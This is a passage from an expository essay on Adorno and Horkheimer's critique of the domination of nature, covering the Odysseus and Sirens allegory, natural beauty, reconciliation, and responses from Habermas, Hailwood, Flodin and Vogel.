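# Adorno on the Domination of Nature and Reconciliation with It

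## Domination of nature in the story of Odysseus and the Sirens

Theodor W. Adorno (1903–1969) was a German philosopher, sociologist and music critic, and a leading member of the Frankfurt School, the thinkers around the Institute for Social Research in Frankfurt. Their social philosophy, critical theory, aims to explain a society in order to free people from its forms of domination. Adorno extended this inquiry to the domination of nature (*Naturbeherrschung*), in which people treat nature only as material to control and use. He argued that people gained power over nature by mastering their own drives and one another, and in the process lost much of what they had wanted that power for. He thought a different relation to nature, which he called reconciliation, was still possible.

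Most of the argument is in four texts. In 1932 Adorno, then a young lecturer in Frankfurt, gave the talk *The Idea of Natural History*. The Nazis soon drove him out of the university, and in exile in California he wrote *Dialectic of Enlightenment* (English translation 2002) with Max Horkheimer, the Institute's director. They circulated it among friends as a mimeographed typescript in 1944, and a Dutch firm published it in 1947. *Negative Dialectics* (1966; Dennis Redmond's translation, 2001) contains Adorno's theory of knowledge, and *Aesthetic Theory*, which he left unfinished, came out in 1970. According to Deborah Cook's *Introduction* to *Adorno on Nature* (2011), Adorno pursued the project of the 1932 talk in all his work.

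### Adorno's terms

External nature is the non-human world, and internal nature is the human body with its drives, needs and feelings. A farmer masters external nature when she drains a marsh, and internal nature when she forces herout of bed at five to do it. Instrumental reason is reasoning that finds efficient means without examining the ends they serve, as when a dispatcher shortens a delivery route without asking whether anyone needs the goods.

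Identity thinking means treating a thing as nothing more than an instance of some concept. A timber buyer looks at an old oak and sees four cubic metres of hardwood. The estimate may be correct, but it misses the lean of the trunk, the hole where the owls nest and the bench that three generations have sat on. Adorno calls whatever a concept fails to capture in a thing the nonidentical. *Adorno Reader for Hegel 1313 Updated* (2026) uses the example of a piece of furniture, which also has more to it than any attempt to know it takes in. Adorno is not recommending that people stop using concepts. Henry Pickford and Lambert Zuidervaart (2024), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theodor W. Adorno*, stress that he claims no direct access to the nonidentical either. People come upon it when a thing turns out to differ from what its concept led them to expect.

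Second nature consists of social arrangements that people have made but that appear to them as fixed as natural laws. Tenants, for example, talk about rising rents much as they talk about rain. Adorno took the idea from the Hungarian philosopher Georg Lukács, who wrote of a "world of convention" that people create and then no longer recognise as their own.

Natural history, in Adorno's sense, is a method for showing what is historical in apparent nature and what is still natural in history. A heath looks wild, for example, but centuries of grazing made it. A housing market looks entirely man-made, yet the need for shelter and the fear of losing it drive the people who bid in it. Adorno asks the interpreter to do both together, reading history as nature where it seems most historical and nature as history where it seems most natural. Following Walter Benjamin, he says that transience joins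 the two, since both natural and historical things come into being and pass away.

The last of these terms, the priority of the object, is the thesis that mind depends on material things more than they depend on mind, although people know them only through concepts. Someone with toothache needs the concept "toothache" to tell the dentist what is wrong, but the pain can stop her thinking, and she cannot end it by thinking. The object can also be social. In *Negative Dialectics*, Adorno remarks that people encounter the primacy of something larger than themselves every day, and prefer to repress it.

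### From fear to compulsion

In *The Concept of Enlightenment*, the opening essay of their book, Horkheimer and Adorno use "enlightenment" to mean the whole advance of thought since the earliest myths, not just the eighteenth century. They trace it back to fear. People at the mercy of storms and hunger cry out at what they do not know, and the cry becomes a name for it. Stories grow up around the name, then rituals, and a ritual is already an attempt to influence what happens. This is why one of the book's two main theses is that myth is already enlightenment. The priest who attributes thunder to Zeus and the physicist who attributes it to electric charge both want an explanation that covers everything. Since people feel free of fear only when nothing unknown remains, the effort to explain has no obvious stopping point.

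Francis Bacon (1561–1626), the English philosopher and statesman, gave the effort to dominate nature its modern programme. He complained that people had discovered printing, artillery and the compass by luck, and he wanted systematic inquiry instead. He compared knowledge that merely satisfies the mind to a courtesan, who is for pleasure and not for offspring, and thought knowledge should aim at "operation", or practical results. "The sovereignty of man lieth hid in knowledge," he wrote. Writing during the Second World War, Horkheimer and Adorno update his list of inventions with radio, the dive bomber and remote control. Anyone who can pay for a method of getting results can use it, in the factory or on the battlefield, and they conclude that people now study nature in order to dominate both nature and other people.

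People have to calculate things to command them reliably, and calculation works on things that are alike. So whatever does not fit "the standard of calculability and utility" falls under suspicion. Horkheimer and Adorno see the same operation in the market, where a coat and a sack of grain become comparable once each has a price. People do gain power this way, but Horkheimer and Adorno think that gaining it estranges them from the things they have power over. They compare such people to a dictator, who knows his subjects only so far as he can manipulate them.

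Estrangement from nature leads to compulsion because human beings are part of the nature they have learned to treat as interchangeable stuff, and so they are treated the same way. Horkheimer and Adorno count it as a blessing that the market disregards people's birth, but it also shapes the abilities they are born with to whatever happens to sell. People then experience the resulting order as brute fact. Poverty and unemployment come to look as untouchable as the medicine man once did under the protection of his gods. This is the other main thesis, that enlightenment reverts to mythology, because people who set out to escape fate have built themselves a new one in the form of second nature.

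In *The Concept of Enlightenment*, Horkheimer and Adorno suggest that the detachment with which a thinker surveys things as mere objects first belonged to landowners who had others handle the things for them. If so, rule over people was there from the start and helped form the habit of abstraction, which partly explains why power over nature turns into power over people. They support this with the Homeric songs and the Hindu hymns of the Rig Veda, which they date to an age of warrior overlords. The argument is thin as history, but it matters a good deal for how one reads the book, because a habit that grew out of a social order might change with it.

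Horkheimer and Adorno use magic as a contrast to show what they think was lost. A shaman's rite addresses this wind, this snake, or the demon in this sick person. The shaman imitates the demon to frighten or appease it, and what he does to an enemy's hair or spear is supposed to befall the enemy. Horkheimer and Adorno call such behaviour mimesis, which means relating to something by becoming like it or responding to it, rather than classifying and controlling it. Sacrifice already loosens the tie to the particular. When a hind dies in place of a daughter, one creature stands in for another, which is a step towards logic. But the chosen victim is holy, and nobody may swap it for another animal in the herd. In the laboratory any rabbit will do, and the researcher, they write, "mistakenly" sees the suffering animal as a mere exemplar.

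Horkheimer and Adorno do not dispute that we can learn from a drug trial only because one rabbit can stand for others. In their view, the mistake is to suppose that the rabbit is only a specimen. They do not want to return to the shaman's magic either, since magic is also a pursuit of power, and they call it "bloody untruth".

### Past the Sirens

*The Concept of Enlightenment* takes its main illustration from Book XII of the *Odyssey*, in which the Sirens sing to passing sailors and no one who hears them can keep away. It interprets their lure as the lure of the past. The Sirens know everything that happened at Troy, including what Odysseus himself went through, and they offer it to him as living pleasure when he has spent years hardening himself into a man whose one purpose is to get home. Warned by the goddess Circe, he stops his crew's ears with wax, tells them to row with all their strength,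 and has them tie him to the mast so that he alone can listen.

The danger outside the ship stands for external nature. Although the Sirens are demigoddesses, Horkheimer and Adorno read Homer's monsters as old powers of nature that have acquired something like legal claims. Scylla and Charybdis, for example, could be explained as currents too strong for small boats, and they have a right to whatever comes between their teeth. Odysseus is physically weaker than any of these creatures and cannot fight them, so he looks for a loophole. Under the ancient contract, whoever hears the song must succumb, but the terms do not specify whether the listener may be tied up. Odysseus has himself tied up, succumbs as the contract requires, and sails on. Bacon similarly advised that we can command nature in action by letting it lead us in invention.

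Odysseus also faces a danger within himself, because he wants to go to the Sirens. The more the song attracts him, the tighter he has the crew tie the ropes. Horkheimer and Adorno compare him with the later bourgeois who denied themselves happiness more strictly as growing wealth brought it within reach. They write that humanity had to injure itself terribly before a stable, purposeful self existed, and that every childhood repeats some of this.

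The rowers cannot hear the song and are given no choice about it. They know that the song is dangerous, but not that it is beautiful. Horkheimer and Adorno see them as forerunners of modern factory workers because they cannot talk to one another, pull to a common rhythm, and look straight ahead. When Odysseus signals with his head to be released, they leave him tied up to save him and themselves.

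Both Odysseus and his rowers lose something. Horkheimer and Adorno borrow from Hegel's account of master and servant, in which the master enjoys things without working on them and so loses touch with their resistance and independence. The rowers are close to things but cannot enjoy their work. Odysseus can enjoy the Sirens' song, which might have changed his life, but only as art. He listens without moving, like a man at a concert, and his cries for freedom have about as much effect as applause.

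An episode in an epic cannot prove that civilisation had to take this course, and Horkheimer and Adorno claim less than that when they call it a "prescient allegory". The scene does show clearly how three kinds of mastery depend on one another, since the crew would stop rowing without the wax in their ears and Odysseus would be lost without the ropes. The comparison with a factory is looser, because it requires seeing Odysseus on the ship as a landowner and his companions as hired labourers. A more interesting mismatch is that the ship is in real danger, whereas Horkheimer and Adorno believe that modern society has the capacity to abolish poverty for good. If they are right, modern society keeps the restraints that the wax and ropes represent after the emergency that justified them has passed.

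The excursus on Odysseus, a longer study later in the same book, explains what he loses by having himself tied to the mast. Horkheimer and Adorno argue that sacrifice was always partly a swindle, because people gave the god something in order to make him serve their own purposes. Odysseus turns this procedure on himself. He repeatedly gives up the present for the future, becoming both priest and victim, like Odin in the Norse story, who hung on a tree as a sacrifice to himself. "The history of civilization is the history of the introversion of sacrifice," they write, by which they mean renunciation. But Odysseus suppresses the living body and its wishes, which he was trying to keep alive. A self that survives by giving up everything it wanted to survive for preserves only a set of functions, and the means replace the end.

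Horkheimer and Adorno say that in what they call "wrong society", all who renounce give away more life than they get back, and the benefits of their renunciation go largely to somebody else. Without the restriction to wrong society, the claim would look false, because people often put off pleasures and do well out of it, like a runner who skips a night out and gets to run her marathon. Horkheimer and Adorno also reject simply grabbing happiness under present conditions, since anyone who did so would lose even the little that self-preservation leaves.

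Horkheimer and Adorno also discuss the Lotus-eaters, whose fruit makes sailors forget home and work. Odysseus drags his weeping men back to the ships. Horkheimer and Adorno think he is right to reject the Lotus-eaters' life, because dull contentment is only an illusion of happiness, and real happiness comes from overcoming suffering. But they think he is wrong to use force and put the men in irons. So they do not advocate returning to an earlier, easier state, and they describe Odysseus's self-denial as standing for a future society that would no longer need self-denial.

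### Did Horkheimer and Adorno reject reason?

Read quickly, this is a case against reason itself. If thinking began as a way of getting power over nature, and such power always rebounds on people, then reason was corrupt from the start and will stay so. *Adorno's Failed Aesthetics of Myth* (1999) attributes to Horkheimer and Adorno the view that reason is "always instrumental reason". Richard Wolin, one of several critics quoted in the Institute for Social Ecology's *Redeeming Reason* (1998), finds in the book "an integral and irrevocable relationship between reason and domination". In *The Entwinement of Myth and Enlightenment* (1982), Jürgen Habermas, Adorno's former assistant, calls it Horkheimer and Adorno's "blackest, most nihilistic book" and accuses them of using reason to discredit reason.

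These readers have a basis in the text. Horkheimer and Adorno write that "Enlightenment is totalitarian" and that power and knowledge are synonymous, and they trace even chains of logical inference to the hierarchy of a divided society. They also find the whole pattern of domination in Homer. Since his poems predate the steam engine by some two and a half thousand years, the pattern is hard to blame on any particular economic system.

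The first evidence against this is in the preface, where Horkheimer and Adorno say they have no doubt that freedom in society is inseparable from enlightenment thinking. They admit that this is a *petitio principii*, an unproven assumption. They add that the criticism of enlightenment should prepare a positive concept of it. These statements of intent settle little, however, and their later arguments are better evidence.

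Horkheimer and Adorno argue in *The Concept of Enlightenment* that mind does not exist without some mastery of nature. They compare a concept to a tool that fits a thing where one can take hold of it, and they argue that thinking deceives itself when it pretends not to separate and objectify. Mystical union with nature is therefore not a way out of domination. But if mind requires mastery, and mastery breeds compulsion, a determinist can object that mind cannot escape compulsion. The reply depends on distinguishing the mastery that any thinking creature needs, such as shelter, tools and names for things, from a domination that treats nature only as material. Horkheimer and Adorno rely on this distinction but never draw it clearly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Zuidervaart has urged finer distinctions of this sort.

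Horkheimer and Adorno's remarks on machines are harder to reconcile with the determinist reading. They write that machinery "mutilates people today, even if it also feeds them". Yet they also argue that rulers who want to control everybody through tools, language and machines have to let everybody learn to use them, so these no longer belong to the rulers alone. In their view, industrial technology could serve a freed society, and they say outright that the obstacle is a social context that makes people blind, not technology as such.

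For Horkheimer and Adorno, the abstract concepts that distance people from nature also let them measure the injustice which that distance prolongs. If a firm calls its couriers independent contractors but fixes their hours, routes and pay, only someone who has the general concept of independence, and takes it seriously, can point out that the couriers lack it. A shaman or a Lotus-eater could not make this kind of criticism, because it depends on general concepts. Horkheimer and Adorno follow Hegel in calling it determinate negation, in which the critic holds a thing to its own claim and learns something specific from its failure to meet that claim.

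*Redeeming Reason* goes further and reverses the causal order. It argues that domination among people deformed reason, so reason could recover if that domination ended. The essay is openly partisan and relies on Horkheimer's *Eclipse of Reason* (1947) and Adorno's later work for its clearest passages. But Schmidt (1998), in *Language, Mythology, and Enlightenment*, offers some independent support. He compared the 1944 typescript with the 1947 book and found that Adorno had removed much of the Marxist vocabulary. For example, the typescript blamed conformity on working conditions in "class society", which the book shortened to "society", turning a claim about one type of society into a claim about all of them. Schmidt attributes the changes to caution rather than a change of mind. If he is right, some of the fatalism that readers find in the book comes from these changes in wording.

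On balance, the determinist reading gets Horkheimer and Adorno's conclusion wrong, but it does expose a weakness in their argument. They trace domination back to Homer and can name no society that has done without it, so it is contingent only in a rather abstract sense. They planned to explain in a sequel how enlightenment might be rescued, but Schmidt records that they never wrote it. The book itself presents this rescue as a possibility and gives some reasons for not ruling it out.

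Much of the possibility rests on the idea that reason can examine itself. Axel Honneth, a later Frankfurt philosopher, tries to defend *Dialectic of Enlightenment* against the charge of self-contradiction by reading it as deliberate exaggeration, meant to make people see their society afresh. Pickford (2025), in *Reason and Self-Reflection in Dialectic of Enlightenment*, replies that this reading leaves unclear how the self-examination that Horkheimer and Adorno keep demanding is to take place. They call this self-examination the "remembrance of nature within the subject", meaning reason's recognition that it grew out of nature and remains part of it.

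The argument is roughly that human beings learned to reason because they were frightened, needy animals trying to stay alive. As they got better at it, they forgot this and came to see the reasoning self as separate from the body and entitled to rule it. But the drive to survive kept working in them, all the more blindly because they now mistook it for pure rationality. In this sense people remain enslaved to nature even as they master it, as Odysseus obeys a compulsion of his own when he orders the ropes tighter. Once they recognise the compulsion as a piece of nature in themselves, they can ask what it is for. The answer lies in the body, whose needs they had treated as an obstacle, because staying alive has no purpose without the body's wants and pleasures. Horkheimer makes a similar claim in *Reason Against Itself*, where he calls reason's account of how it shrank into an instrument of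 self-preservation "a condition of its recovery".

Remembrance in this sense does not restore a lost unity, and those who practise it go on using concepts and tools. But they give up the belief that the defences humanity has built against nature, including its institutions of command, will deliver freedom by themselves. On the ship, remembrance might let Odysseus understand that the longing he fights is his own, but the rowers would still have wax in their ears. Horkheimer and Adorno accept this limit when they say that overturning existing conditions takes practical action, which theory can keep from going blind but cannot replace.

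## Natural beauty and the hope of reconciliation

A person can recognise that she is part of nature, as Horkheimer and Adorno ask her to, and still have no idea what living on better terms with the rest of it would be like. Adorno thought people get their best hint of this when something in nature strikes them as beautiful. In *Aesthetic Theory*, Adorno (1970) notes that since Friedrich Schelling, around 1800, philosophers of beauty had written almost entirely about works of art, and that natural beauty had come to seem a dull, antiquarian topic. In his view, they had repressed the topic rather than outgrown it.

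### Kant, Hegel and the demotion of nature

Immanuel Kant (1724–1804) thought that art may surpass nature in form, but that only natural beauty arouses a direct interest in people who have cultivated their moral feeling. He imagined a man of excellent taste who leaves a room full of fine objects that "minister to vanity" to look at nature, and he credited this man with a beautiful soul.

G. W. F. Hegel (1770–1831) reversed the ranking. He grants that living nature is beautiful, because life is the first form in which reason appears in the physical world. But an animal is beautiful only for the mind that perceives it, not for its own sake or in order to look beautiful. Hegel considers this kind of beauty deficient, and he thinks the deficiency makes art necessary, because in art the mind produces beauty deliberately.

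Hegel considers natural beauty defective because it is indeterminate and escapes fixed concepts. Adorno answers that this indeterminacy is the substance of beauty. He traces Hegel's objection to an idea of human dignity that Kant began and that Friedrich Schiller and Hegel carried into aesthetics. On this view, only what the free subject can credit to itself deserves attention. Such freedom is "unfreedom for the other" because it treats whatever mind did not make as mere material for mind, and so extends the domination of nature into the theory of art.

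Adorno's case is stronger as a claim that the philosophy of art and the exploitation of nature share a habit of mind than as a claim that philosophers such as Hegel caused the damage. He also concedes that the turn against natural beauty made possible "immeasurable progress" in understanding art. On Marta Tafalla's reading, more attention to natural beauty might have slowed the exploitation of nature. Daniels (2021) objects in *Figurations of Nature in Kant and Adorno* that Tafalla overlooks how strong the economic interests are, and how readily they can use natural beauty for their own ends.

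### Old towns and birdsong

Adorno argues that the enjoyment of natural beauty, which people tend to assume was always open to anyone, has a history and depends on some safety from nature. People whom nature overpowers have no room for its beauty, and people in earlier centuries, who found wild country terrifying, preferred nature in symmetrical arrangements. He also claims that farm work leaves little appreciation for landscape, but he calls this well known and gives no evidence. Changes of taste are easier to document. Wilhelm von Humboldt, writing about the Basque country around 1800, criticized a magnificent craggy landscape for its lack of trees and said a well-situated city needed a mountain. Adorno guesses that the same landscape would have seemed delightful fifty years later.

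Adorno thinks people probably began to count largely man-made scenes as natural beauty only in the nineteenth century. He calls such a scene a cultural landscape, and his example is a hill town built from the stone of its own hill. Usually nobody planned the effect. Visitors see in such a town a life from before industry did violence to the surface of the earth, and they still find it more humane "in spite of all proof to the contrary". The contrary evidence includes poverty and fear, since masons often used local stone because they could not afford to cart any other, and hilltops appealed to people who expected raiders. Adorno considers this hardship part of the beauty. He thinks the old walls move people partly because of "the real suffering of the past", and he says that the cultural landscape resembles a ruin even while the houses are standing.

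Owen Hulatt, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aesthetics in Critical Theory* (2025), concludes that for Adorno images of reconciliation with nature lie only in the past, in older and less bad ways of exploiting it. But Villani (2021), in *Aesthetic performativity and natural beauty*, gives evidence that he looked for them in modern things too. In his travel essays, Adorno writes that the aeroplanes over Lucca go rather well with its Renaissance ramparts, and that even the motorway to Pistoia cannot hide the beauty of the Tuscan countryside. Villani also quotes his remark that the cultural landscape is beautiful as a "schema" of what technology could do once it had become peaceful. On this evidence, the old town matters less as something lost than as an early, rough example, made under compulsion, of what people might one day do freely.

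Birdsong has the same double character. Adorno writes that no feeling person with anything left of the European tradition can hear a robin after a shower without being moved. The bird seems to sing for no one's benefit, outside all commerce. Yet Adorno also finds something frightening in the sound. He denies that it is really a song, since the bird is under a "spell" and can only obey. A robin sings to hold its territory and cannot choose to do otherwise. The listener is looking for freedom "in the old unfreedom", and the slight chill he may feel is distantly related to Odysseus's fear of the Sirens.

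One can object that a robin is not unfree, since there is no other life it is being kept from choosing. That seems right, but Adorno's argument still holds, because it depends only on the claim that people cannot learn to be free by copying a creature that acts from compulsion, however lovely its song.

### More than is there

Natural beauty matters to the rest of Adorno's philosophy because he takes it to be "the trace of the nonidentical in things under the spell of universal identity". A timber buyer who has recorded an oak as four cubic metres of hardwood may look up at it one evening and feel that it has something to tell him, though he could not say what. Adorno says that what is beautiful in nature appears to be more than what is literally there. Neither size nor symmetry is a test of this beauty. He holds that every part of nature can become beautiful, but also that Tuscany is more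 beautiful than the surroundings of Gelsenkirchen, a coal town in the Ruhr. He admits that these two judgements are in tension.

Adorno allows that nobody can be sure what nature expresses, but he denies that the buyer is only projecting his own longing onto the tree. The buyer has to be receptive to the experience, yet he cannot have it just by deciding to. Adorno therefore counts it as evidence for the priority of the object. The evidence is modest, because people cannot choose their moods either, so the experience could still be a projection.

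The same unpredictability explains his scorn for tourism. He says planned visits to famous views are mostly futile, because the more intently people observe nature, the less they notice its beauty, unless it has already caught them unawares. The tourist industry sells these planned visits. Natural beauty began as a protest against the wigs and formal gardens of absolute monarchs, but once the tourist industry sold it to holidaymakers, nature became "a nature reserve and an alibi". People who enjoy it congratulate themselves on their sensitivity, and advertise that sensitivity in the personal columns. This is somewhat snobbish, and Adorno wrote about his own holidays in Lucca and the Swiss Alps. But the word "alibi" is apt. Philosophy World Democracy's *Dolphins in Venice* (2021) describes the pictures of dolphins and swans that people shared early in the Covid-19 pandemic as proof that nature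 was healing itself. The pictures were inaccurate or doctored, and they let viewers feel that the damage was mending without anyone having to stop causing it.

Adorno thinks artists cannot preserve natural beauty by painting it, because it is already an image, a momentary appearance, and copying it turns it into a thing and so destroys it. He therefore considers pictures of the Matterhorn and purple heather kitsch. The French Impressionists avoided this mistake by putting signs of civilisation into their landscapes. He argues that art imitates "natural beauty as such", by which he means the way a natural thing seems to speak without stating anything. Goethe's short poem "Wanderer's Night Song" does this with words, and in Anton Webern's music a single pure tone can turn into something like a sound of nature without depicting one.

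Camilla Flodin, in *Art and threatened, threatening nature* (2010), infers that natural beauty can carry criticism of society only through art, because on its own it hides the domination that made it safe to enjoy. Daniels resists readings that subordinate the experience of nature to that of art in this way. Adorno's remarks offer support for both views, and art and natural beauty seem to depend on each other. He says that the image of nature survives through its complete negation in artworks, but also that nobody can genuinely experience art without experiencing natural beauty, and that a feeling for art may have to begin with nature in childhood.

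Adorno's most puzzling claim is that nature, as it appears in its beauty, "does not yet exist". He means a nature that nobody dominates, rather than physical things such as the Alps, which plainly do exist. He thinks people glimpse the possibility of such a nature in, for instance, cloudless southern days that end as peacefully as they began and give the feeling that all is not lost. He also suggests that under different relations of production, technology could help nature "to attain what perhaps it wants". The "perhaps" is important, because it is unclear what a river or a mountain could want. *Adorno on the Possibility of Nature* (Reno, 2023) offers a more manageable version, which judges people's treatment of nature by the chances they missed in their past dealings with it. For example, an engineer who straightened a river could have left it room to flood, and we can recognize this without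 knowing what the river wants.

### What reconciliation would be

Adorno never sets out a theory of reconciliation, but some of his scattered remarks fit together. In *Negative Dialectics* he writes that reconciliation would free the nonidentical from coercion, including the coercion of forcing things to fit concepts. In his late essay *On Subject and Object* (1969) he describes peace as a state in which different things take part in one another and none dominates. Applied to people and nature, reconciliation is a state in which they remain different and neither dominates the other.

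This rules out fusion with nature, which would erase the difference between people and nature. Adorno also has no nostalgia for the condition before people had a separate self, which he describes in the essay as dread of blind nature. Nor can reconciliation rely on a return to an earlier state, since the world without domination that natural beauty calls to mind "probably never existed". Better management is worth having but falls short of reconciliation, because a forestry service that fells only as much as grows back still treats the forest as a stock of timber.

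Adorno comes closest to picturing reconciliation in "Sur l'eau" ("On the water"), a short piece from 1945 in *Minima Moralia*, his book of aphorisms. He asks what the goal of an emancipated society would be, and he dislikes the usual answers, such as the fulfilment of human possibilities or the richness of life. He finds tenderness only in the crudest answer, that no one should go hungry any more. Grander answers tend to describe a person who is always busy, making things and never satisfied. Adorno recognises in this person the factory's ideal of endless production, which socialists had also adopted. He suggests that a free society might grow tired of development and "out of freedom leave possibilities unused", instead of rushing to conquer other planets. People might lie on the water and look peacefully at the sky.

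Adorno's image of a person floating on water resembles what he has ruled out. He describes the person as doing nothing, "like an animal", and speaks of a process that ends in its origin, yet he had sided with Odysseus against the Lotus-eaters, who were content to do nothing. The difference is that the floating person belongs to a humanity that has abolished want and knows what else it could be doing. Leaving a possibility unused is an achievement only for someone who has it. A society that could dam a valley, but has enough electricity without doing so, might leave the valley as it is. Its restraint would come neither from poverty nor from careful management of resources.

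Adorno says little more than this, on principle. He takes up the biblical ban on images, and "Sur l'eau" gives a practical reason for it. People model their pictures of a better world on the present one, which is why they came to imagine the emancipated human being as someone like a foreman. Presenting natural beauty as a reconciliation already achieved would also help to excuse a world that is still unreconciled. These are good reasons to distrust blueprints, but they do not explain how to tell a less dominating practice from a more dominating one. Nor does the definition help with malarial mosquitoes, for example, which few people would want to leave in peace.

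### Should people want to overcome alienation from nature?

Simon Hailwood, a philosopher at Liverpool, observes in *Alienations and Natures* that philosophers usually discuss alienation as something bad to overcome, and suggests that in some environmental settings it may be "not wholly bad". Hailwood (2015), in *Alienation and Nature in Environmental Philosophy*, accordingly distinguishes several senses of alienation for different contexts. His view is attractive because a hiker who feels at one with the wolves she is watching has probably stopped noticing them, and she would respect them more if she accepted that they are strangers to her. If Adorno wanted reconciliation to end every kind of estrangement, it would remove the strangeness in nature that deserves respect.

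In *Art and the Possibility of a Liberated Nature*, Flodin (2019) agrees with Hailwood that people need the idea of alienation from nature to understand their predicament, but disputes his account of Adorno. She argues that reconciliation, for Adorno, is neither complete synthesis nor absolute alienation. *Negative Dialectics* favours her reading, because Adorno says there that the happiness of a reconciled condition would lie in letting what is alien remain distant and different even when it is near.

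Describing reconciliation as "neither synthesis nor alienation" still leaves much open, and Flodin turns to art to make it more specific. Flodin's *Aesthetic Unity* explains that a successful artwork achieves a unity that points towards reconciliation, without a harmony that overrides whatever does not fit. Villani discusses an essay on the Impressionists that makes the idea more concrete. Adorno admired how these painters combined rivers with railway bridges, and he called it counterpoint, after the musical technique in which independent melodies sound together and each remains audible. The comparison and Flodin's approach share a weakness. The painter decides where both the river and the bridge go, so their differences survive inside an order that one party has made. Hailwood's separate senses of alienation may also be more useful to someone facing a particular decision, because they at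 least prompt her to ask which kind of distance is at issue.

### From beauty to obligation

Jürgen Habermas thinks that even if people do glimpse an undominated nature in a landscape, nothing follows about how they should treat it. *Aesthetics, Ethics and Nature in Adorno* reports his view that moral and aesthetic claims are of different kinds and that it is a mistake to run them together. Habermas therefore charges Adorno with "utopian aestheticism".

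Stone (2006), in *Adorno and the disenchantment of nature*, describes the connection that Habermas misses. In her reading, artworks and Adorno's way of arranging concepts let people find natural beings mysteriously meaningful, because these beings embody histories of immeasurable suffering, and this experience makes people feel guilty and averse to dominating nature. This is plausible as psychology, but people can feel guilty without having done wrong, so the guilt is not yet a justification.

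Beauty is also a poor guide to where the wrongs are. Flodin cites a figure of about 1.4 billion pigs slaughtered each year in the global livestock industry, and hardly anyone finds a pig shed beautiful. A poisoned lake can be a beautiful colour. If the experience of beauty were what justified concern, the lake would have a stronger claim to it than the pigs.

Adorno may not need such a strong connection. He writes that the language of nature "does not make judgments". The timber buyer learns under the oak that his description of it was incomplete, and this is enough to refute the view that nature is nothing but material. Deriving an obligation from this requires a further premise, such as that suffering ought to stop, which Adorno certainly believed but which the experience of the oak does not supply. So Habermas is right that the experience alone cannot justify the moral claim, though it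 can remove a false belief that had kept the moral question from coming up.

### Nature in its own terms

Philosophers in the English-speaking world took up natural beauty again at almost the same time as Adorno. Ronald Hepburn's essay on its neglect appeared in 1966, and the field of environmental aesthetics grew out of it. Many philosophers in this field want to appreciate nature "in its own terms". According to Daniels, Allen Carlson and Yuriko Saito take this to mean that a viewer needs some natural science, or at least common knowledge, to see a glacier properly, just as she needs to know something about Cubism to see Picasso's *Guernica* properly. Malcolm Budd replies that this leaves out what is aesthetic about the experience and emphasizes the observer's disinterestedness, while Arnold Berleant favors immersion over both.

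For Adorno the terms themselves have a history. Daniels proposes that a viewer also needs to know the history of domination, including the displacement of the people who lived on the land. In Yosemite Valley, for example, a geologist can explain the granite walls, but the open meadows that early tourists admired owed much to the Ahwahneechee, who had regularly burned the undergrowth. A militia drove them out in 1851. Visitors who took the valley for untouched wilderness were mistaken about what they saw. Bernstein (2025), in *Adorno in the Anthropocene*, extends the point to the whole planet, arguing that what people had always called nature was only one historical formation of it, the mild and stable climate of the last 11,700 years, which human activity has now broken up.

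The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry takes the contrast further and says that, in critical theory, "mere nature" is not a proper object of aesthetic experience. Adorno remarks that untouched alpine moraines look like slag heaps. But he also defends the grandeur of mountains, which reminds people how little their bustle matters, and his example of the robin is not a cultural landscape. He is better read as claiming that history always shapes how people see wild things.

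Carlson or Saito could accept a good deal of this, since fire ecology is a science and improves how one sees a meadow. It is harder to say whether the expulsion of 1851 is part of the aesthetic experience of the meadow or a separate fact that a decent visitor ought to know. A defender of appreciating nature "in its own terms" can say that the grass looks the same either way. Adorno would reply that it looks different to someone who knows about the expulsion, just as a hill town looks different to someone who knows its history.

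## Steven Vogel's case against the idea of nature

If the meadows of Yosemite look the way they do because people burned the undergrowth, it is unclear why we should still call them nature. Steven Vogel, a philosopher at Denison University in Ohio, thinks we should stop using the word "nature". He works in the tradition of critical theory, and he reached this conclusion while trying to repair the position of Habermas, who had given up on reconciliation with nature.

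### Where Habermas draws the line

Habermas distinguishes two ways of acting. In work, people look at things from outside and choose whatever means will get the result. In conversation, they address each other as "I" and "you" and owe each other reasons. Habermas objects when the first way of acting takes over the second, as when a hospital manages its patients the way it manages its linen. He thinks technical control is the proper relation to things that cannot reply, such as the linen. Kidd's *Technology and Nature* discusses the hope of Herbert Marcuse, another Frankfurt School philosopher, for a "new science" that would treat nature as an "ally". Habermas rejected this hope. Habermas (1968) also faults Marx for never explaining how a science of human beings, which should criticise ideology, differs from natural science, whose meaning is instrumental.

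On this view, "domination of nature" is at most a metaphor borrowed from the way people treat one another. According to Nelson (2011), in *Revisiting the Dialectic of Environment*, Honneth similarly holds that talk of reifying nature, or turning it into a mere thing, makes sense only by reference to what people do to each other.

Nelson replies that the line between people and nature falls in the wrong place. Habermas excludes animals from the community of those who can hold each other to rules, but then adds that they benefit "for their own sake" from people's duties towards sentient creatures. Nelson points out that Habermas must accept either that people have duties to beings who can never return them or that animals count only indirectly. The theory also has trouble with the human body, because people are animals too, and reserving dignity for partners in conversation excludes much of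 human life. A newborn, for example, cannot exchange reasons with anyone. A Habermasian can say that she will one day, but a nurse who picks her up is responding to her crying rather than to that future ability.

This is a good answer to Habermas for creatures that can suffer, but it does not show that anyone can dominate things that cannot suffer, such as a river.

In *Critique of Power* (1985), Honneth makes a separate complaint, that Adorno sees everything people do together as an extension of their mastery over nature and so loses sight of "the social in society". The Sirens episode partly supports him, since the rowers have wax in their ears and nobody on the ship bargains, mutinies or persuades anyone. Strazzeri (2025), in *Adornian "Meditations" on the domination of nature*, defends Adorno by pointing to the climate activists who have targeted artworks since 2022. They threw pea soup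 at the glass over Van Gogh's *Sower at Sunset* in Rome and emptied eight kilograms of flour over a car painted by Andy Warhol in Milan. She argues that such protests escape the logic of domination through art, which is where Adorno looked for an escape. But more examples of resistance do not answer Honneth, whose complaint is that Adorno's theory cannot account for resistance. Activists who plan a protest together and hope to persuade a public are engaged in the kind of interaction that Honneth thinks Adorno left out. Strazzeri also concedes that some of the public was shocked only on behalf of the paintings.

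### Two cures for alienation

In *Against Nature*, Vogel (1996) keeps Habermas's idea that people settle questions of value by talking to each other, but rejects his strict separation of people from nature. He spends much of the book arguing that critical theorists never settled on a view of nature because they had inherited two incompatible ideas of alienation.

One idea of alienation comes from Hegel by way of Lukács. On this view, alienated people have made something and mistake it for an independent power. Traders, for example, adjust to prices as if to the weather, although their combined adjustments produce those prices. Their alienation ends when they recognise the thing as their own doing and take charge of it. The other idea comes from romantic thought, especially the "philosophy of life" popular in Germany around 1900. On this view, alienated people have cut themselves off from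 something they did not make, and their alienation ends when they find a way back to it.

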